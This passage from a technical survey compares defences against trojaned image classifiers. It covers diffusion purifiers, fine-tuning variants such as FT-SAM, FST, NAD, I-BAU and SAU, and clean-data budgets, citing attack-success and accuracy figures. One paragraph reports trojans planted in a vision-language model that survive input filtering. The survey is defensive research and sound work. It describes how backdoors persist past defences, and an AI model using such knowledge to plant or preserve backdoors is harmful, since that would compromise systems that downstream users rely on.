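SemPurify had the highest recovery accuracy on all three datasets, by about ten points on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and four on Imagenette. But DataElixir kept more clean accuracy than SemPurify on each dataset, and SampDetox let through slightly fewer attacks on CIFAR-10.

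How well these methods work depends heavily on the trigger, which the averages don't show. Against a simple patch on traffic signs, BDMAE had a higher recovery accuracy than SemPurify (97.7% compared with 92.8%) because it leaves the rest of the sign unchanged. But BDMAE failed against the blended cartoon, and 97% to 98% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB still succeeded. Some diffusion methods also fail against blended triggers. On Imagenette, DataElixir and SampDetox each let through about 97% of attacks with blended noise, while ZIP let through 4.6% and SemPurify 0.3%.

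No published comparison includes both TRIM and SemPurify, and ranking them indirectly would be risky because their papers report very different results for ZIP. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that 88% of blended attacks on ImageNet-10 got past ZIP, while Yu and colleagues measured 4.6% for blended noise on the same photographs. The two teams used different triggers and classifiers, and may have set ZIP's blur differently.

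### Details that the model invents

A restored image can look right to a person but lose the details that distinguish its class. Sun and colleagues warn that this happens when the images differ from the diffusion model's training data, for instance in resolution. Traffic signs are an obvious case, because only a few strokes separate a speed limit of 30 from one of 50. SampDetox reduced average clean accuracy on GTSRB from 98% to 52%, and even SemPurify lowered clean accuracy by about seven points. The filters that Do and colleagues trained on clean traffic signs lowered it by less than one point on the same dataset. The attacks and classifiers were different, but the gap suggests that filters work much better when trained on the kind of images they will process than when they rely on general image knowledge.

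Yu and colleagues also ran SemPurify on Imagenette using only the list of words to describe the content. For four of the triggers, attack success fell below 0.4%, but clean accuracy was only 57% to 71%. Many different buildings fit the words "church" and "tower", so the model could change more of the picture, which removed nearly all the triggers but also some of the subject. Adding the numerical description brought clean accuracy back to between 77% and 84%, but up to 6% of attacks then succeeded.

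Filters of this kind may also fail when the suspect model does more than classify. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, planted trojans in a model that answers written questions about pictures. On one standard set of questions, a patch trigger still worked 80% of the time after ZIP, 88% after BDMAE and 95% after SampDetox. They attribute this to the trigger drawing the model's attention away from the question and towards the picture, and changing the pixels barely disturbs that effect. The test was hard because half of the fine-tuning examples carried the trigger and BDMAE had to run without its label score.

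### The time each picture takes

An ordinary autoencoder filter processes each picture once, whereas a diffusion model may run dozens of times per picture, and searching for a trigger requires further runs of the classifier. At the speeds Yu and colleagues measured, 10,000 pictures would take about 35 minutes with BDMAE, an hour and a half with SemPurify, and 34 hours with SampDetox. SemPurify's half a second per picture may be acceptable for a door camera, but a car that has to read signs in moving traffic would need a faster filter. SemPurify also needs almost 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, over three times as much as any of the other five filters.

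For TRIM on ImageNet-10, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report about seven seconds per picture on a high-end consumer graphics card. This is hard to reconcile with their other measurements. They found about 50 regions in an average picture, and a single repainting with the diffusion model took 5.9 seconds, so testing every region would take about five minutes. TRIM's memory reduces this time, but after 1,000 pictures 28% of the regions still needed repainting, which would take well over a minute per picture. They don't explain the difference. A lighter version with a smaller segmentation model and the OpenCV routine takes about 0.02 seconds for segmentation and about the same for each repainting, but the paper gives no attack success rate for it on the larger photographs.

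If the vendor offers the classifier only as a remote service, the number of queries also matters. BDMAE sends at least 25 altered versions of every picture to the classifier, and TRIM may send dozens until its memory fills up. A buyer charged per query would pay for all of them, even if the classifier never had a trojan.

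## Which changes make benign fine-tuning remove more trojans?

Fine-tuning does not make a classifier slower at labeling images, so it suits a buyer who cannot accept the delay of a slow input filter. But plain fine-tuning often leaves the trojan working, because clean images correct the trojan's neurons too little or not at all. Researchers have tried to fix this with larger weight changes, a second network that guides the first, altered clean images, and invented triggers.

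### Raising and lowering the learning rate

A high learning rate removes trojans quickly but damages normal classification, while a low rate preserves both the trojans and normal accuracy. Sha and colleagues alternate between the two in super-fine-tuning. For about the first ten passes through the data, the learning rate repeatedly climbs steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back. In the remaining passes, it rises only to 0.001. The high rates are meant to make the network stop responding to the trigger, and the low rates let it recover its normal accuracy.

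The earlier example of a trojan that shares a neuron with the clean task suggests why the peaks work. Halving the neuron's outgoing weight took 50,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, but would take 5,000 at 0.1. If the large steps also disrupt the network enough to raise the probability it wrongly assigns to the target class from 0.02 to 0.5, the gradient grows 25-fold and 200 steps are enough.

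Sha and colleagues tested the schedule on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a faint blended trigger, using the whole clean training set. Ordinary fine-tuning left attack success at 97.8% after 100 passes. Super-fine-tuning reduced it to about 8%, roughly the rate expected by chance with ten classes, and clean accuracy was 93.7%. When they had only a tenth of the data, the peak learning rate affected how well the method worked. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes, the blended trojan's attack success was 98.8% with a peak of 0.1 and 0.4% with a peak of 0.3. The higher peak also lowered clean accuracy, from 91.9% to 88.1% in the matching CIFAR-10 test.

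*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that clean training removes a trojan, and that starting with a large learning rate and then shrinking it speeds this up. The proof assumes that the error is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and so has a single lowest point. Clean training then ends at the same weights wherever it starts. Neural networks don't satisfy this assumption, because the outgoing weight of a neuron that is silent on clean inputs can take any value without changing the clean error. The error is therefore flat in the direction where the trojan lies.

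The choice of layers to train can matter as much as the learning rate. Some buyers download an encoder, a network that turns pictures into features, and add their own classifier. Sha and colleagues trojaned such an encoder, and the attack worked 99.8% of the time when the buyer trained only the added classifier. Training the encoder as well cut this to 12.7% in one pass, at an ordinary learning rate. In earlier work by Gu and colleagues, a trojan survived when they retrained a classifier of American traffic signs on Swedish ones, but they had frozen the layers containing the trojan.

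### Testing the neighbouring weights

Zhu and colleagues, who had measured how little plain fine-tuning changes a classifier's weights, noticed that the neurons most closely linked to a trojan tend to have large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, uses this to concentrate the training on those neurons. It adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low error:

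min over w of max over ε of E(w + ε), with ‖ε/|w|‖ ≤ ρ

Here E is the error on clean images, ε is a temporary change to the weights w, and ρ limits its size. The limit divides each change by the size of the weight it applies to, so large weights may move further. For each batch, FT-SAM takes three steps:

1. It finds the change ε that raises the clean error most, using the gradient at the current weights.
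2. It computes the gradient again at the displaced weights w + ε.
3. It returns to w and subtracts this second gradient, multiplied by the learning rate.

The first step changes each weight by an amount approximately proportional to the weight's square multiplied by its gradient. Suppose two weights are 4 and 1, both have a gradient of 0.1, and ρ is 0.5. The first weight then moves by 1.94 and the second by 0.12. The large weight changes by almost half and the small one by about an eighth, whereas plain fine-tuning would change both by the same amount. If the network relies heavily on the large weight, the network's error rises after this step, and the gradient computed there is larger than the first.

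FT-SAM can't directly perturb a silent neuron's weights, because the formula leaves any weight with a gradient of exactly zero unchanged. It can perturb the layers that feed the neuron, which may make the neuron active. Zhu and colleagues found that neurons more closely tied to the trojan had larger gradients under FT-SAM, but not under plain fine-tuning.

With 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training data, FT-SAM reduced the average success rate of ten attacks from 95.7% to 2.5%, and no attack succeeded more than 4.9% of the time afterward.

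### Moving the last layer

Feature shift tuning (FST), which Min and colleagues proposed in 2023, forces a large change in one place. The method replaces the last layer's weights with random ones and then trains the whole network with the loss

L_FST = E + α⟨v, v₀⟩, with ‖v‖ = ‖v₀‖

where v is the last layer's current weights, v₀ is the vendor's original weights, and α sets the strength of the push. The angle brackets mean that matching weights are multiplied and the products added. If v₀ is (3, 4), the sum is 25 for the same weights, 0 for (4, −3) and −25 for (−3, −4), so a lower loss means a last layer that points further away from the vendor's. The second condition keeps the layer's overall size fixed. Without it, training could lower the loss for ever by making the reversed weights larger.

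The last layer now uses the earlier layers' output differently, so the earlier layers have to change the features they produce for the classifier to label clean pictures correctly. This change is meant to break the link between the trigger's features and the target class.

In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) tested FST with 5% of the clean data and got uneven results. On CIFAR-10, warping and Input-Aware triggers worked no more than 2.3% of the time after FST, but a simple patch still worked every time. The attacker had poisoned 10% of the training images, a rate at which Min and colleagues had found that even plain fine-tuning generally removes trojans.

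### Using a fine-tuned copy as a teacher

In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which Li, Lyu and colleagues proposed in 2021, the teacher is a copy of the classifier that the buyer has already fine-tuned on clean images. The buyer then fine-tunes the original with a loss that rewards both correct labels and internal activity like the teacher's:

L_NAD = E + β Σ ‖A_student − A_teacher‖

The sum runs over several layers, and β sets the weight of the comparison. A is a layer's attention map, which shows where in the picture the layer responds most. To compute it, NAD squares each channel's output at each position, adds the squares across channels, and scales the map to length 1. For example, if two channels output 3 and 0 in the left half of a picture and 0 and 4 in the right half, the map is (9, 16) before scaling and about (0.49, 0.87) after.

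NAD computes these maps on clean images, so comparing them can't directly correct a neuron that outputs zero on all of those images, because the squared output and its gradient are both zero. The teacher must also have lost all or most of the trojan, since otherwise the student learns to imitate a trojaned network.

NAD removed far more trojans in *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) when its teacher had lost the trojan. *TARE* tested NAD on 14 CIFAR-10 classifiers trojaned with a patch trigger, and counted a trojan as removed if attack success fell to 5% or less. The first version mistakenly fine-tuned the teacher at a learning rate that left its trojan intact, and NAD removed none of the 14 trojans. With a teacher that had lost the trojan, NAD removed 13, and attack success on the remaining classifier was 13.8%.

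NAD may also have done poorly against blended triggers on MNIST because its learning rate was too low. Do and colleagues had lowered the published rate to protect clean accuracy. A buyer can tell when the rate is too high because clean accuracy drops, but has no such signal when it is too low.

### Keeping the shapes and changing the textures

Another approach changes the pictures instead of the training rule. In ConFoc, Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava separate a picture's content (its shapes) from its style (its colours and textures). They reason that a network learns a trigger as a mixture of both. Training the network to give the same label to many versions of a picture that share only their content should therefore make it rely less on everything else, including the trigger.

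ConFoc creates these versions with VGG16, a public image classifier. Each new picture starts as random pixels, which the method then adjusts to reduce the loss

L = λ × (difference in content) + (difference in style)

The content term compares VGG16's features for the new picture with its features for the clean picture, position by position. The style term compares the new picture with a separate style image, such as a painting. For every pair of channels in a layer, it multiplies their outputs at each position and adds up the products. The sum is the same whether both channels respond in the top half of a picture or both respond in the bottom half, so it describes texture reasonably well, capturing which features occur together but not where.

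The buyer fine-tunes the classifier on the original clean pictures, content-only versions of them, and up to eight restyled versions of each picture, all with their true labels. Two to four styles were usually enough. The classifier can then label ordinary pictures without a filter. Restyling the inputs did not stop the attacks if the classifier had not been fine-tuned this way.

Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava tested a white patch on traffic signs and two triggers on a face recogniser, a small square and a watermark across the face. For the two face trojans, the attacker had retrained a finished network and designed each trigger to excite chosen neurons. The table shows results with the smallest clean sets, between 1.7% and 3.3% of the original training data. Each cell gives attack success, then recovery accuracy.

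| Trigger | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | ConFoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on traffic signs | 93.8%, 8% | 0.0%, 96% | 0.0%, 96% |
| Square on faces | 99.7%, 3% | 0.2%, 83% | 0.7%, 96% |
| Watermark on faces | 81.2%, 19% | 9.1%, 84% | 0.1%, 91% |

Plain fine-tuning had already removed the patch trojan, so the restyled pictures could not improve on that result. They mainly improved recovery accuracy on faces. After plain fine-tuning, the square almost never produced the attacker's label, but one in six marked faces still got a wrong label. ConFoc corrected most of these mistakes.

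ConFoc also removed a trojan when the attacker had anticipated the method and planted the trojan using restyled pictures that contained the trigger. But Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava excluded triggers blended over the whole picture, because an attacker would have to edit the image after the camera takes it. The results therefore don't show whether restyling helps against blended triggers, which are among the hardest for plain fine-tuning to remove.

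In *DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2021), the buyer fine-tunes the classifier on clean pictures altered by one set of transformations, then applies another set to every picture before classifying it. The first set is meant to weaken the trojan, and the second to disrupt whatever trigger remains. Qiu and colleagues chose the two sets by comparing 71 functions normally used to add variety to training data, and report that the combination worked against eight attacks. The method needs control over both the weights and the inputs, but its simple transformations take far less time than a diffusion model.

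### Training against invented triggers

The remaining methods create substitutes for the trigger, as some filters do, so that fine-tuning has something to correct. I-BAU (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) searches for one small change to the pixels that causes as many mistakes as possible when added to many clean pictures. It trains the classifier to label the changed pictures correctly, then searches for a new change. SAU (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) searches for a separate change for each picture that pushes both the network being trained and the vendor's original to the same wrong label. Such a shared mistake may come from the trojan, so SAU trains the new network to stop making it.

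Zhu and colleagues tested FT-SAM alongside I-BAU and NAD. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10 for five of the ten attacks, with 5% of the clean data. The LF trigger is a smooth pattern spread over the whole picture.

| Trigger | Plain fine-tuning | NAD | I-BAU | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Input-Aware | 65.9% | 10.4% | 8.9% | 1.1% |
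| Blended picture | 82.2% | 55.0% | 6.0% | 4.9% |
| LF | 93.9% | 75.5% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Average of all ten | 38.8% | 23.7% | 5.7% | 2.5% |

None of the additions helped much against the patch and the warp, because plain fine-tuning had already removed the trojan. The additions differed on the last three triggers. I-BAU was much more effective than NAD against the blended picture and LF, but its average clean accuracy was the lowest of the four, at 88.2% compared with 92.1% for FT-SAM.

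### Reconstructing what the trigger does inside the network

I-BAU and SAU search for changes to the pixels, while Iwahana and colleagues search for changes to the features that enter the last layer, where any trojan's effect must eventually appear. The last layer computes a weighted sum of these features, so the smallest change that produces a given label can be calculated exactly.

For each class k, the method looks for a shift s that turns every clean picture into that class:

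minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)·(x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every picture i and every other class j

Here x̂ᵢ is the list of features for picture i, and wₖ is the list of last-layer weights for class k. The condition requires class k to score at least as high as every other class. For each pair of classes, only the picture with the worst score difference matters. With 2,500 pictures and ten classes, this reduces the number of conditions per target from 22,500 to nine.

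A small network shows how the shift exposes a trojan. Suppose there are three classes, A, B and C, and four features. Each of the first three features adds its value to the score of one class. The fourth is silent on clean pictures and adds four times its value to the score of B, the attacker's target. The clean pictures have these features:

- A: (0.8, 0, 0, 0)
- B: (0, 0.8, 0, 0)
- C: (0, 0, 0.8, 0)

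The smallest shift that makes the network classify all three pictures as B is about (−0.02, 0.05, −0.02, 0.18), which has a length of 0.19 and lies almost entirely in the silent feature. The smallest shift towards A or C is three times as long, at 0.57, because no silent feature makes those classes reachable with a small shift.

The method therefore compares the lengths for all classes to find one that is unusually short. It computes a score for each class by subtracting the average length and dividing by the standard deviation, then selects a class whose score is below a threshold, which was −2 on CIFAR-10. For six different trojans, the target class scored between −2.35 and −2.92, and no other class scored below −0.55. In a classifier without a trojan, the lowest score was −1.48.

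The method then fine-tunes the classifier with two error terms. The first is the ordinary error on clean pictures. The second is the error against the true labels after the suspicious class's shift is added to each clean picture's features. In the three-class example, the silent feature now has a value of 0.18 during training, so its outgoing weight has a gradient and training on clean labels can correct it.

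The next table gives Iwahana and colleagues' averages over the same six attacks, with clean accuracy first and attack success second in each cell. All the defences used 5% of the clean training data. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are two sizes of a common network design.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Traffic signs (GTSRB), ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7%, 99.7% | 94.2%, 99.0% | 92.2%, 99.5% |
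| Fine-pruning | 93.5%, 19.6% | 94.8%, 65.4% | 91.4%, 13.6% |
| FST | 93.4%, 39.9% | 89.7%, 35.5% | 91.6%, 21.5% |
| FT-SAM | 92.9%, 2.0% | 94.6%, 34.1% | 90.3%, 6.5% |
| SAU | 90.0%, 1.1% | 92.9%, 0.1% | 88.2%, 2.6% |
| Shift in the features | 92.2%, 2.4% | 93.9%, 2.4% | 89.4%, 1.7% |

The new method is the most consistent compromise in the table, though not the best in every column. FT-SAM did slightly better on both measures in the first column, but on traffic signs it left the patch trojan with 100% attack success and the blended trojan with 61%. SAU removed more trojans than the new method on ResNet-18 but lost one to two points more clean accuracy. The new method did worst against the patch trojan on CIFAR-10, which still worked 10.9% of the time.

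It also assumes that the attacker has a single target class, which Iwahana and colleagues call the main limitation to overcome. Because of how the score is calculated, this limitation is severe when there are few classes. With ten classes, one unusually short shift can score as low as −3. If two target classes have equally short shifts and the other eight are alike, both score exactly −2 and neither falls below the threshold. With three such target classes, the lowest possible score is about −1.5, close to that of the classifier without a trojan. In an all-to-all attack, every class is a target, so there may be no outlier to find.

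The threshold also varied between datasets, as did the weight of the second error term. Iwahana and colleagues used a threshold of −3.5 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The shortest shift in an untrojaned Tiny ImageNet classifier scored −2.45, so the CIFAR-10 threshold would have raised a false alarm. The weight of the second term was 0.1 on Tiny ImageNet and 2.0 on traffic signs. A buyer could check a threshold on untrojaned classifiers of the same kind, but choosing the weight well would require a trojan to test against.

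### How far the results depend on the training recipe

The same defence can work against a type of trigger in one laboratory and fail against it in another. Zhu and colleagues found that fine-pruning reduced the patch trojan's attack success rate on CIFAR-10 to 0.8%. Iwahana and colleagues found that fine-pruning left the rate at 100%, even though they used the same dataset, the same share of clean data and a similar network.

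Xu and colleagues traced part of this variation to learning rates. They applied plain fine-tuning, with no teacher or other addition, to the 14 classifiers from their NAD experiment at three rates. A rate of 0.01 removed none of the trojans, 0.02 removed one, and 0.05 removed all 14, with an average attack success of 1.8%. If a comparison uses a well-chosen rate for a new method and a poor one for plain fine-tuning, the new method can therefore appear to produce an improvement that a higher rate alone would have produced.

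The vendor's training also affects how well fine-tuning removes trojans. BackdoorBench fine-tunes at a learning rate of 0.01 for 100 passes. With these settings, attack success fell to 1.5% on BackdoorBench's own patch-trojaned classifiers, but to 37% on those of Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues then retrained their classifiers with recipes closer to BackdoorBench's. The table shows the average attack success after each defence, across eight classifiers in the first row and three in each of the other two.

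| How the trojaned classifier was trained | After fine-tuning | After NAD |
|---|---|---|
| 40 passes at a rate of 0.1 | 37% | 48% |
| 40 passes at a rate of 0.01 | 13% | 44% |
| 100 passes at a rate of 0.01 | 2% | 2% |

Lowering the vendor's learning rate was not enough by itself, and Xu and colleagues do not name a single cause. The trojan in the last row's classifiers was also slightly weaker to begin with (90% attack success, versus about 95% in the second row), which may have made it easier to remove. Iwahana and colleagues trained their trojaned classifiers at a learning rate of 0.1, which may help explain why the patch was so persistent in their tests.

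The type of trigger made an even larger difference within BackdoorBench. Xu and colleagues ran fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD on 11 classifiers with a patch trojan, and all 33 attempts succeeded. They also ran the same defences on 23 classifiers with four kinds of trigger that spread over the whole picture, and only one of the 69 attempts brought attack success down to 5%.

The more elaborate methods showed no clear advantage where the trojan was easy to remove. In further tests by Xu and colleagues with patches, warping, and a trigger that reduces the number of colours in the picture, plain fine-tuning succeeded in 36 of 39 attempts, FT-SAM in 35, SAU in 37 and I-BAU in 31. A published success rate for one recipe may not apply to a buyer's model, because the buyer doesn't know which kind of trigger it has and usually doesn't know the vendor's learning rate or number of passes.

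## How much clean data do the defences need, and of what kind?

Most of the defences described so far learn from clean images, and a buyer may have few. Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava raised this problem in ConFoc. In their view, the 2017 autoencoder and re-training both assume a clean training set of unrestricted size. Their comparison of methods lists both as needing a "large" set, and fine-pruning and ConFoc as needing a "small" one.

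The objection holds for the autoencoder. Liu and colleagues trained it on 60,000 images, as many as the vendor used for the classifier, and report no test with fewer. The images needed no labels, which makes them much easier to collect. But a buyer with 60,000 clean images could also have the suspect classifier label them, since nothing in them activates the trojan, and train a new network on those labels. About 2% of the labels would be wrong, but the new network's training data would not contain the trigger. The filter would then save the buyer little more than the work of training that network.

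Re-training made do with 12,000 images, but all of them needed labels.

A small clean set can also closely match the classifier's training data. For traffic signs, Villarreal-Vasquez and Bhargava set aside 10% of the images by taking three of the 30 photographs of each physical sign. Most of the other photographs of each sign went into the training data, so the clean set covered every sign the classifier had learned from. A buyer who photographs signs in another town wouldn't have that advantage.

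### Training a filter on 350 images

Do and colleagues measured the effect of having less training data on their three filters (IF, VIF and AIF), using the Input-Aware trojan on CIFAR-10. The full set had 7,000 images, equal to 14% of the original training data, and the smallest had 350, equal to 0.7%.

The test had two versions. In the first, every filter trained for 600 epochs, or passes through its data. In the second, filters with fewer images made more passes, so that the total number of training steps stayed the same. For example, if each step used a batch of 50 images, one pass through 7,000 images would take 140 steps, and 600 passes would take 84,000. With 350 images, a pass would take seven steps and 600 passes would take 4,200, so the filter would need 12,000 passes to reach 84,000 steps.

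Each cell gives the loss of clean accuracy, then the attack success rate.

| Filter | 7,000 images | 350 images, same number of passes | 350 images, same number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF | 4.47 points, 16.4% | 25.93 points, 6.7% | 4.87 points, 21.0% |
| VIF | 7.67 points, 3.1% | 27.80 points, 5.7% | 11.27 points, 4.7% |
| AIF | 5.28 points, 5.3% | 26.13 points, 4.0% | 7.83 points, 13.0% |

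With the number of training passes fixed, VIF lost 20.1 points more with 350 images than with 7,000. Extra training on the same 350 images recovered 16.5 of those points, so undertraining caused most of the gap and the shortage of images accounts for only 3.6 points. An autoencoder starts with random weights and needs many training steps to produce even a recognisable picture, however many images it has.

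Undertraining is easy to miss because it often reduces the number of successful attacks. An undertrained filter blurs the trigger along with the rest of the image, so the undertrained IF let through 6.7% of attacks, while the fully trained one let through 16.4%. A buyer can avoid undertraining by setting aside some labelled clean images and training the filter until the classifier's accuracy on them stops rising.

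With the number of steps fixed, a shortage of images mainly raised attack success. AIF let through 13.0% of attacks instead of 5.3%, and IF let through 26.3% with 700 images. VIF never let through more than 4.7%, probably because its information penalty works the same way on small and large sets.

Despite these results, the objection may still apply to the 2017 autoencoder. All three newer filters train partly on the classifier's errors, so they use what the classifier learned from the vendor's 50,000 images, while the 2017 filter learns only from its own training images. The experiment also covers only one trojan and one dataset.

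### Fine-tuning on 1%, 5% and 10% of the training data

Most of the recent tests of fine-tuning give the buyer 5% of the training set, as does BackdoorBench, by Wu and colleagues. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) tested defences against six attacks on CIFAR-10, using 5,000, 500 and 50 clean images. With fewer images, attack success after fine-tuning and fine-pruning was considerably higher. Oddly, clean accuracy was higher after training on 500 images than on 5,000.

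Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested more closely spaced amounts of clean data. They trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers with a patch trojan and ten matching ones without it, which help to explain the pattern. One defence was fine-tuning for ten passes at a learning rate of 0.02. The other was a version of fine-pruning that deletes 30% of the channels in most layers before ten passes of fine-tuning. A trojan counts as removed if attack success is at most 5%.

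| Clean-data budget | Fine-pruning, accuracy lost by the twin | Fine-pruning, trojans removed | Fine-tuning, accuracy lost by the twin | Fine-tuning, trojans removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.79 points | 9 of 10 | 0.28 points | 0 of 10 |
| 5% | 2.17 points | 9 of 9 | 0.97 points | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | 1.72 points | 9 of 9 | 1.06 points | 1 of 10 |
| 20% | 1.21 points | 10 of 10 | 0.72 points | 6 of 10 |
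| 100% | 0.28 points | 9 of 9 | −0.08 points | 10 of 10 |

Fine-pruning removed nearly every trojan at every budget, but it lowered accuracy more when the buyer had little clean data. Deleting channels damages the network, and the fine-tuning that follows has to repair it. At the 1% budget, the trojan-free twin was still 3.79 points less accurate after fine-tuning. Five defence papers that Xu and colleagues audited report accuracy losses of between 0.2 and 3.6 points, apart from a few gains. Fine-pruning's losses on trojan-free networks cover nearly that whole range when only the budget changes, so a published loss is hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

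Plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy least with the smallest and largest clean samples. With 500 images and batches of 128, ten passes take only about 40 steps, so the classifier hardly changes and keeps both its accuracy and its trojan. With 10% of the data, they take about 390 steps, enough for the classifier to learn the peculiarities of a small sample but not enough to remove most of the trojans. With 100%, the sample is as varied as the vendor's own data, so the classifier loses little accuracy.

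The number of steps therefore grows with the amount of data here, as it did when Do and colleagues fixed the number of passes. Xu and colleagues conclude that the number of steps, not the number of images, causes the accuracy loss. They didn't repeat the series with the number of steps fixed, so we can't tell from it how many trojans 500 images would remove with longer training. Their other experiments suggest that a buyer has alternatives to collecting more data. With the same 5% budget, raising the learning rate from 0.02 to 0.05 let fine-tuning remove every trojan instead of only a few.

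More data doesn't guarantee removal either, since the blended trojan that Sha and colleagues tested survived ordinary fine-tuning on the whole CIFAR-10 training set.

Some methods need much less. Adversarial neuron pruning, proposed in 2021, deletes the neurons whose disturbance harms the classifier most. It kept attack success below 5% with only 50 images. But it removed only 3 of 14 trojans when Xu and colleagues applied it to their own classifiers with 5% of the data and limited how much accuracy it could lose. For three attacks, *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) reports nearly the same reduction in attack success with every amount of data it tried.

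### When 1% is 78,000 pictures

The same percentage of clean data is harder to obtain for larger classifiers, which train on far more images than CIFAR-10 contains. While 5% of CIFAR-10's training set is only 2,500 small images, *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that 1% of ImageNet-6k, a web-scale collection, is over 78,000 images, more than all of CIFAR-100. At five seconds per image, checking them would take one person about 108 hours.

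The paper also measured how much data fine-tuning needed on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs. The attacker had poisoned only 2,000 images. Removing the trojan completely, without lowering the classifier's accuracy by more than two points, took about 40% of the clean training set, or 512,466 images. This trojan was a hard case because its triggers can send a picture to any class the attacker chooses. The learning rate was also low, at 0.001, and the test doesn't show whether a higher rate would have needed fewer images. Still, a buyer with half a million verified photographs, like one with 60,000 clean digits, could consider training a new classifier.

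### Images the classifier has already seen

Two clean sets of the same size can give very different results. A buyer might pick clean images out of the vendor's own training data, take new ones from the same source, generate them, or collect them elsewhere. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, compared these options, using clean sets equal to 5% of the original training data:

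- Seen images came from the data used to train the trojaned classifier. The researchers knew which images they had poisoned and left those out.
- Reserved images came from the same dataset, but the classifier had never trained on them.
- Synthetic images came from generative models.
- Brightness-shifted images had lighting changes that the classifier's training did not include.
- External images, used only for CIFAR-10, were ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size.

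One study tested seven attacks and seven defences, running each experiment five times. With every defence, clean images that the classifier had seen in training preserved clean accuracy best, but defences using them sometimes left the trojan in place. For example, fine-tuning on seen images did little against a blended trigger, while fine-tuning on unseen images weakened it more.

Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images push the weights further from the vendor's. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues report a supporting observation about a trojan planted without changing any labels. When the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data, the classifier classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed its neurons' responses to triggered pictures very little. At 10% poisoning, it classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed those responses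 much more.

Unfamiliar images can also reduce the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs. Against a patch trojan on CIFAR-10, switching from reserved to external images lowered clean accuracy by 12.3 points with plain fine-tuning, but by only 3.5 points with the Neural Polarizer, which trains one added layer and leaves the vendor's weights unchanged. A buyer using external images therefore has a reason to prefer a method that changes less of the network.

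### Adjusting the images to suit the classifier

Wei and colleagues propose a remedy called Guided Input Calibration (GIC), which alters the clean images before any defence uses them. It adds a separate small change ε to each image x and chooses the change to solve

minimise ℓ(f(x + ε), y) subject to |ε| ≤ 0.1 at every pixel

Here f is the suspect classifier, y is the true label, and ℓ is the classification error. The change starts at zero and is trained for 100 steps while the classifier's weights stay fixed. The classifier is usually most confident about images it trained on, so raising its confidence in the true label should make an unfamiliar image more like those images.

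The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 after three defences against the patch trojan, first without GIC and then with it.

| Clean images | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM | Neural Polarizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved | 88.7%, 89.1% | 90.2%, 90.3% | 87.9%, 89.0% |
| Brightness-shifted | 88.2%, 88.6% | 89.7%, 89.9% | 87.6%, 89.5% |
| Synthetic | 86.2%, 87.6% | 87.8%, 90.0% | 87.3%, 88.7% |
| External | 76.4%, 85.1% | 79.7%, 87.0% | 84.3%, 86.1% |

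GIC helped most where the images were least like the training data. Attack success was at most 3.3% in every case, so this trojan was too easy to remove to show whether GIC makes removal harder. Against a blended trigger, adding GIC to FT-SAM with external images raised clean accuracy from 80.5% to 88.7% and left attack success almost unchanged (10.1% without GIC, 10.5% with it).

Synthetic images worked much worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. After FT-SAM fine-tuning on them, the classifier with the patch trojan correctly classified only 15.4% of clean images, and GIC raised this to 39.6%. An ordinary network of the same design scores about 58% in BackdoorBench. Attack success was below 0.1% in both cases, but this is weak evidence of a successful defence when the classifier gets most clean images wrong.

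A theorem backs up the idea for a classifier with two classes. Let φ be the list of features that enters the last layer, W that layer's weights, M the greatest length that φ can have, and p the classifier's confidence. If an adjusted image and some training image x′ both get confidence p, then

‖φ(x + ε) − φ(x′)‖² ≤ 4M² − (4/‖W‖²)(ln((1 − p)/p))²

When confidence is equal, the two feature vectors have the same component along W, so they can differ only in directions perpendicular to W. Because their length is at most M, a larger component along W leaves less room for a perpendicular difference. With M = 5 and ‖W‖ = 1, the features can be up to 10 apart when p is 0.5, which is the maximum for any two vectors within that length limit, but at most 3.9 apart when p is 0.99.

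The training image in the theorem could be a poisoned one, though. Adding the trigger to a picture from the target class easily raises the classifier's confidence in the true label, and fine-tuning on that picture would then strengthen the trojan. In an attack with one target, pictures of other classes don't carry this risk, because the trigger would lower the classifier's confidence in their true labels. The limit of 0.1 per pixel rules out adding a bright patch but not a very faint blend. Wei and colleagues found no characteristics of poisoned data in the adjusted images, even for attacks that change the picture only slightly.

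GIC can also make unfamiliar images less useful by bringing them closer to the training data, which sometimes raises attack success slightly. With synthetic images and FT-SAM, the patch trojan's success rate rose from 0.8% to 1.6%.

### When the clean set contains triggers

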